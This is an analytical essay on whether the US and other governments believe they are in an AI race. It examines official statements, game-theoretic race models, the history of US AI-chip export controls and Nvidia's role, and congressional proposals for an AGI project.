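# Do governments believe they are in an AI race? Official statements, policies and the view from Silicon Valley

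## What an AI race is and what would show that a government believes it is in one

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies try to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of their rivals. In politics, the phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Both governments have been rethinking export controls, military purchasing, copyright and liability rules in the name of the race, according to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). Scholars disagree about whether such a race is under way, and some consider it largely an American fiction.

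Governments can talk about an AI race without believing they are in one, and they can also believe in a race that does not exist. To find out what officials believe, one has to know which race they mean and what they would do only if they believed they were in it.

### The basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments care about compute partly because it is far easier to control than ideas are. They can subsidise a data centre or stop a shipment of chips.

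Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) did not impose one on its contributors, but its editors found that most of them described a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as people, over a general range, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar higher, at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A workable middle definition is a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

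In September 2026, the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the switch, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). An official who now speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean only AI.

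### Three contests under one word

The first contest is a race to AGI. Under the strict definition in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an actor races if its actions on frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. The paper argues that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a race in gross domestic product. The line in this case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used this language in 2024 when it recommended a programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

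Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) lay out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In their account, AI systems eventually do most AI research. Each advance then speeds up the next, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses its AI for weapons, cyber operations and missile defence, and becomes able to disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Several of these steps are open to doubt. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because the rival could use decoys and other countermeasures and nobody could test such an attack in advance.

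The second contest is for adoption. In an interview reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said the aim is for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had earlier said that if American companies hold 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. A country can win this contest without building AGI, and the loser can recover later, as losers in the markets for cars and telephones have.

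The third is military. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its senior leaders in January 2026 that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". Winning here means putting AI into weapons, intelligence and planning faster than an adversary can adapt. The department is racing to use AI that companies build, and wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. It does not say what would end the race.

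Some official language does not fit neatly into any of the three. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The remark has the winner-takes-all tone of a race to AGI, but he did not mention AGI and could equally have meant the economy or the armed forces.

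Each idea of winning calls for a different policy. A state that expects AI to decide a war will keep its best models and chips to itself, as AI Frontiers points out, while a state that wants market share will sell them. A great power might also take a middle course and sell them on conditions that tie buyers to its side.

### What counts as evidence

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence but also the weakest, because officials make them to an audience. Bessent was speaking at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, and *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* adds that Trump had aimed similar warnings largely at people who want to restrain data centres or slow AI development. Officials can use a warning about China in a domestic dispute over electricity bills whether or not they believe it. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a government that was racing might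 prefer not to say so.

Private remarks are better evidence of what officials believe than public statements are, because they are made to a smaller audience. But they become public through leaks, memoirs and interviews, and the people who pass them on have their own motives. Officials also exaggerate in private when they want a larger budget.

Laws and budgets commit a government to something, but they are imperfect evidence of what it believes, because many people with different motives vote for the same bill and a budget shows only public money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count low government investment in frontier AI as a sign that no race to AGI is under way. For the United States, this seems to me weak evidence, because a government has less need to spend when its country's companies already spend so much. The Department of War says it will draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars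 that private investors are putting into American AI.

Costly actions are better evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a signal costly if the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or politics, for failing to follow through. It lists four kinds:

- tying hands, where a government makes a public promise that would embarrass it to break;
- sunk costs, which it pays at the start, such as large testing facilities;
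- installment costs, which it goes on paying, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips;
- reducible costs, which it pays up front and can partly earn back later.

Mobilising troops in a crisis is the textbook example of an action that shows a government means what it says, because a government that didn't mean it would seldom go to the expense. We can apply the same test to a government that claims to be racing to AGI. It describes an enormous prize, so it should be willing to give up a great deal to win, and reluctance to give up a modest amount of trade is evidence against its claim.

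CSET notes that governments send some signals without intending to, and that others misread them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the standard theory treats a state's intentions as fixed, when in fact they can change as new people take office and existing officials change their minds. A government's actions in 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what its successor believes in 2026.

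### What a racing state would do

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state that accepts the case for racing prioritises slowing its competitors' frontier development and not slowing its own. Four kinds of behaviour should follow from these priorities, though each could have other causes.

- It would concentrate compute, steering chips, electricity and money to one or a few frontier projects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) predicts that rivalry pushes states this way, towards closer involvement in frontier models and tighter control. But governments also support data centres for the sake of jobs, science and growth, or because companies ask them to.
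- It would deny compute to rivals, as the US controls on selling AI chips to China do. A government might do the same to keep chips out of a rival's weapons, to shelter its own manufacturers, or to have something to give away in trade talks.
- It would impose secrecy: classify research, restrict researchers' movements and stop companies from publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Where secrecy does appear, it may come from companies guarding against competitors, or from officials who want to keep a dangerous model away from criminals.
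- It would accept costs in safety and trade, by waiving tests or forgoing exports. Yet some governments dislike regulation on principle, and a trade dispute may have begun over something else.

A government that shows none of these signs may still believe it is in a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that work on AGI takes place inside commercial clouds, where outsiders can hardly monitor it. The available methods are indirect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests following data centres' electricity use through grid records, tracking chip smuggling, and keeping lists of a rival's most important organisations and researchers. A government may also fail to act on its belief because its ministries disagree or its legislature refuses the money.

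The most useful signs are policies that make sense in some of the three contests but not in others. Light regulation fits all three, so it doesn't show which one a government believes it is in. Chip sales to a rival are more informative because they make sense in a race for adoption but very little in a race to AGI. Axios reports that Krishnan defended such sales by saying they take revenue from Chinese firms such as Huawei, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued at the same event that they help to improve Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture, which is a fair reading if the race is to AGI but less so if it is for market share.

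### Why belief matters

States act on what they think their rivals are doing. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, though Germany had given up on a comparable programme in 1942. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several of the scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

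A false belief about AI could have similar effects. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whatever it can actually do. A government that thinks a rival will soon be capable of a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Such beliefs can form even when the rival's government is not involved. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by the private company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

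International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, other states cannot be sure the steps are defensive and respond in kind, and all of them end up less safe, although none wanted a fight. The dilemma is worst where defensive and offensive preparations look alike, and AI is a severe case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, describe its civilian and military uses as often functionally identical, and Rendall and colleagues write that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

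Whether a state gains by racing can depend on what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing a model in which each of two states scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the supporters underrate the dangers and overrate the prize. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1, so that a state gains by racing only if its rival races too.

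A state that is certain its rival will hold back now gains nothing by racing. But if it has any doubt, racing is the better choice, because racing still scores 1 against a racing rival and holding back scores 0. The paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers, and it responds to the problem by arguing that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Equally, a state that starts racing out of suspicion may cause the race it suspected.

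### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

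A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which is worth nearly 0.3 to it. Standing aside is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the follower overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, its score is 0.3. The follower would then have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, and since standing aside is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, it has no reason to overtake.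 The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

In general the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster for other values follows directly:

| Enmity | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
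| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A race is more dangerous when it is close and the competitors are enemies. In most versions of the model, adding teams increases the risk. The risk falls when skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. If two teams each draw their capability at random between 0 and 1, and enmity stays at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 56% when each knows only its own and 42% when both know both. At an enmity of 1, the three figures are 50%, 67% and 67%. A team that knows neither capability improves its chance of winning only slightly with each precaution it drops. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead.

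The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a good deal. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, capabilities follow one simple distribution, and the teams reach equilibrium without bargaining or learning. The teams need not be states. Most importantly, the model assumes a race from the start, in which each team knows that the others are competing for the same prize and that the first AI will be transformative. Its warning about information therefore applies to knowing how far ahead a rival is, not whether the rival is racing at all. The atomic bomb suggests that this second kind of information can reduce the pressure to race, since better intelligence about Germany would have removed a reason to hurry.

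## US controls on selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Of everything the US government has done about AI, these controls come closest to showing that it believes it is in a race, because they put American companies' sales at risk and invite retaliation. In 2023 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, told investors that China and other affected countries had been bringing in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened the controls, China banned exports to it of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips and military electronics.

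Companies bear most of the direct cost, though, so the controls are weaker evidence that the government believes it is in an AI race than the sums suggest. When the government forbids a sale, Nvidia loses the revenue and the Treasury loses only the tax on it. The government's record of tightening the controls, loosening them and tightening them again is more revealing, because each loosening shows what officials would accept in return for allowing China more access to computing power.

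### How the thresholds worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

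Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992), so a manufacturer could not lower it by quoting the speed for a different format. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip only just met both conditions, which suggests that BIS set them to cover it.

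By November 2022 Nvidia had a replacement for the Chinese market, the A800. It had the same processor as the chip it replaced, and therefore the same score, but Nvidia had cut the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Slower links can delay training, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and chips sit idle while they wait for results from other chips. Good engineering can avoid much of this waiting. In 2023 Nvidia also slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold this version as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

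BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition on links, so any chip that scored at least 4,800 needed a licence. To stop buyers getting round this limit with larger numbers of small chips, BIS also began to measure density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if their density was at least 5.92. A lower band started at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

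Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. It scores 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Because the rules no longer limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Links (GB per second) | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed |
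| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free to sell | free to sell |

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2023 revision also required a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The revision extended the licence requirement for advanced chips, with a presumption of refusal, to all 22 embargoed countries. Some companies later doubted whether the part about foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

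In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would put export controls on that chip the next day. Nvidia sold its H20 chip in China throughout 2024, and the Biden administration left office without restricting it.

### What Biden's officials said they were doing

In 2022, BIS gave mostly military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced chips to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses and produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

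Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had long been content with what he called a sliding scale, staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. This was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A race for adoption would not require so large a lead, since a company whose product is a generation ahead usually wins the customer anyway. The wording therefore suggests a fear of something that a modest lead would not prevent. But Sullivan did not mention AGI, and he discussed biotechnology and clean energy in the same speech.

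Some of the people who worked on the controls took AGI seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to a few officials with ties to the research centre CSET. Among them were Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then worked for the National Security Commission on AI. The government as a whole probably did not share their view in 2022. BIS issued the rule a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by Transformer's account, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI only after that release. They then adopted the view that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

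The best evidence for this is Axios's account of its private conversations with Biden's senior officials, published on 18 January 2025, two days before they left office. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the reporters wrote that China came up in every conversation, that the administration had planned each of its moves to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch", and that officials said nothing else mattered by comparison.

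If this is accurate, the Biden administration believed it was in a race and used chip controls to compete. But the account is the reporters' summary of what they heard from several unnamed people, who were about to leave their jobs and had reason to present four years of policy as a single plan. It is also unclear which race they meant. And the account is hard to reconcile with the lack of restrictions on the H20. Officials who thought that nothing else mattered could have restricted that chip at any time in 2024. They may have judged it harmless because its low score makes it slow at training new models. But its fast memory suits it to running existing models, which seemed less important before developers began to improve their models' answers by letting them reason for longer.

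### The diffusion rule and the case for selling

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, BIS issued its most ambitious chip control, the AI diffusion rule, which would have covered the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely, China and other embargoed countries could have bought almost nothing, and everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland, would have faced a ceiling. For most of this middle group, the ceiling was a total performance score of 790 million up to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also introduced the first controls on the weights of the most capable models.

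Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say the official aim of the AI diffusion rule was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The rule would have kept most of the world's compute in the United States and a few allied countries, and reduced sales to friendly governments. Of all the American measures, it looks most like the conduct of a state racing to AGI, but it never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

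Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told journalists that month that the withdrawal was "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. He also wanted the controls on China lifted. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, turned this complaint into a strategy. He said that winning the AI race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models built on them. The argument is that countries that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's. Huawei can then spend the revenue on better chips, and programmers who write software for those chips become reluctant to switch back. Sacks applied this argument to China too, saying it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China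 to have a reason to build its own. Transformer notes that Nvidia takes the same position. The company called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Sacks's argument is much stronger for third countries than for China. Selling a chip to Brazil or to China takes a sale from Huawei, but selling it to China also adds to the compute of companies that compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether selling to China is worthwhile depends on how long it delays Huawei and how much Chinese developers can do with the extra compute in the meantime. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will give more weight to the compute, because Huawei's future sales matter little if the contest is over by then. Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

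### The H20 ban and the H200 sales

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said the write-off was as big as many semiconductor companies.

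Three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Officials gave two reasons for the change. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which is essentially Sacks's argument. But he also said the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks with China. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would also have to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In late August Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to put this requirement into effect.

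On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its score of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the October 2023 limit. Eight months earlier, the administration had treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell without a licence. Trump did not extend the permission to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

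BIS set out the terms in a rule published in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case for chips that scored under 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) are stricter than the announcement had suggested:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for the chip, and its production must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them.
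- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military user, and must screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- A third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

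The testing requirement also helps the government collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but these chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States to be tested in an American laboratory, so the government can tax them as imports. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips.

Under the 50% cap, if American customers receive 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers can receive at most 50,000, so China never gets more than a third of the two countries' combined supply. The cap and the ban on Blackwell chips keep the United States ahead in both the number and the quality of its chips, though by a limited margin, which seems to be what officials wanted. The policy is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

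### Smuggling and rented chips

A Chinese developer that cannot legally buy a controlled chip can still get one through smugglers, usually by way of a company in another Asian country, or rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of copying Anthropic's technology and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so, according to Axios (2026).

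The smuggling case that has drawn the most attention concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Three days after the resignation, BIS announced a rule on rented chips, effective 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total score of 12 million, and operators must add together the scores of data centres that work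 as one.

The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s, a small cluster for frontier AI. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total score of 32 million. A data centre that already supplies more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American, because BIS considers chips sold there more likely to be diverted. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

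The official reason for the restrictions is more direct than it was in 2022. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says they are meant to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, but the White House now uses that term for AI in general, so the phrase does not show that officials have superintelligence in mind. An exemption shows their aims more clearly. Chinese companies can still rent chips for systems that recommend products and videos, because BIS does not see the same threat in those systems. The government is therefore willing to let Chinese companies earn money with American chips, but objects when they train capable models.

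The rule's origins were also partly domestic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a thing. Bessent had publicly blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the measure could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The scandal may have affected when the rule was issued, but officials had already been working on it for some time.

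### Huang's testimony and the mood in Congress

Huang had long said that he knew of no diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 1 December 2026 members of the House of Representatives questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He began with a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). The top House Republican involved said that Huang had "recanted" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

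Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. He said Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that he defended Nvidia's licence applications, in which the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

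Nvidia's chief executive had changed how he talked about the AI race. In his opening statement he said that America "must win the global AI competition" and that he had been slow to see Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He was under investigation and had obvious reasons to say this, and it committed him to little, since he could have said the same while arguing for more exports.

The government's handling of Megaspeed is harder to reconcile with a belief that it is in an AI race. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice from BIS that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. A government that thought these chips might decide a race to AGI would presumably have sent one. Gioino points out that if officials suspected Megaspeed as early as 2024, Huang's defence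 is easier and Lutnick's position more difficult.

Senators from both parties were angry, for different reasons. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that this race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). This contradicted the White House advisers who had made market share their measure of success. Scott spoke of sovereignty and lasting dominance, which implied that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development at home, and objected to the chip sales because they could help the Chinese military. Both would keep the chips out of China, though Warren's argument does not depend on a race to AGI. Their committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick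 in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Congress has so far complained more than it has legislated. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a clause that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators removed the clause in December, the same week Trump approved sales of the H200. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The November rule has much of the same effect without a new law, but a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the diffusion rule.

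### Which race the reversals fit

Rendall and colleagues argue that Washington is not consistently racing to AGI, and give the permission to ship H200s as their example. It is hard to see why a government in such a race would sell its only serious rival a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the one it had just banned, and a 25% share of the revenue is a poor reason to do so.

Rare-earth magnets are a better explanation. China makes about 90% of the world's supply, and American car and weapons factories cannot run without them. A government could believe firmly in a race to AGI and still make concessions if its rival could close those factories within weeks. This might explain the H20 decision in July 2025. It explains the H200 decision less well, because China had by then been discouraging its companies from buying the H20, and the US gains little from offering a concession that China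 does not want.

Sacks sees the race as one for adoption, so he thinks the US wins by selling the chips. His account explains the end of the diffusion rule very well and the return of the H20 fairly well. It explains the details of the H200 policy poorly, since a seller seeking market share would not limit itself to half of its domestic shipments or add a 25% charge that makes Huawei's chips look cheaper. It does not explain the November 2026 rule. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia already runs on the American technology stack, and it depends on American suppliers more than it would if it owned the chips. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are also the sort of customers Sacks wanted to win from Huawei, and their companies now need a licence.

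Trump may have loosened some of the controls for reasons that had little to do with an AI race. Nvidia gave $25 million towards his White House ballroom a couple of months before he allowed the H200 sales, as Huang confirmed to the Senate, and Trump's investment accounts hold millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says outside institutions manage the investments independently, according to The Straits Times. The revenue share is itself a motive, because Trump likes deals that bring in money.

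The simplest explanation for the inconsistency is that the officials involved disagree. Sacks and Lutnick argued for selling. The Treasury and the National Security Council took over the November rule from the Commerce Department, but its announcement still included a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Officials can promote American technology in Brazil while restricting it in China, but the two are hard to separate when Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. BIS will have to choose between these aims when data centres in Singapore and Malaysia apply for licences to keep their Chinese customers.

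## The US Congress and the proposal for a government AGI project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a government programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Congress controls the federal budget and could have funded the programme, but instead it created a Pentagon committee to study AGI, with no budget of its own.

The recommendation went well beyond earlier advice to Congress. In 2021 another commission had told Congress that the United States must win an AI competition with China, but it had treated AGI as one research topic among several.

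### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a defence bill in 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other 14 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sell computing to the government.

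The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, found that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change, and that the government was neither organising nor investing to prevent it. The main recommendations were expensive:

- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025, and the Pentagon should give up weapons unsuited to that kind of warfare.
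- Civilian funding for AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of $2 billion in 2022.
- The United States should keep its chips at least two generations ahead of China's, and coordinate export controls on chipmaking machines with its allies.
- The vice president should lead a new White House council on technology competition.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work, the commission's two leaders, put the cost of rebuilding American chip manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion. They expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in the years ahead.

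Most of this belongs to a military race or a race for adoption. The commission wrote that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon", and its plan had no single goal that would end the contest. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the same report, lists more general AI last of five research directions, after topics such as running AI on small devices. One sentence in the report's conclusion resembles the case for a race to AGI, stating that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", but the commission used this to argue for broad investment in research, staff and factories. The commission also opposed a complete break with China and thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the South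 China Morning Post. A government racing to AGI would be unlikely to want its scientists to keep working with the other side.

Congress adopted the commission's proposals that had other supporters. In 2022 it provided $39 billion for chip factories, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had suggested, partly because a chip shortage had recently halted car production and many members wanted the jobs. Congress provided far less than the proposed $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. The commission had more influence on the executive branch. According to Transformer, it shaped both policy there and the choice of people who carried it out.

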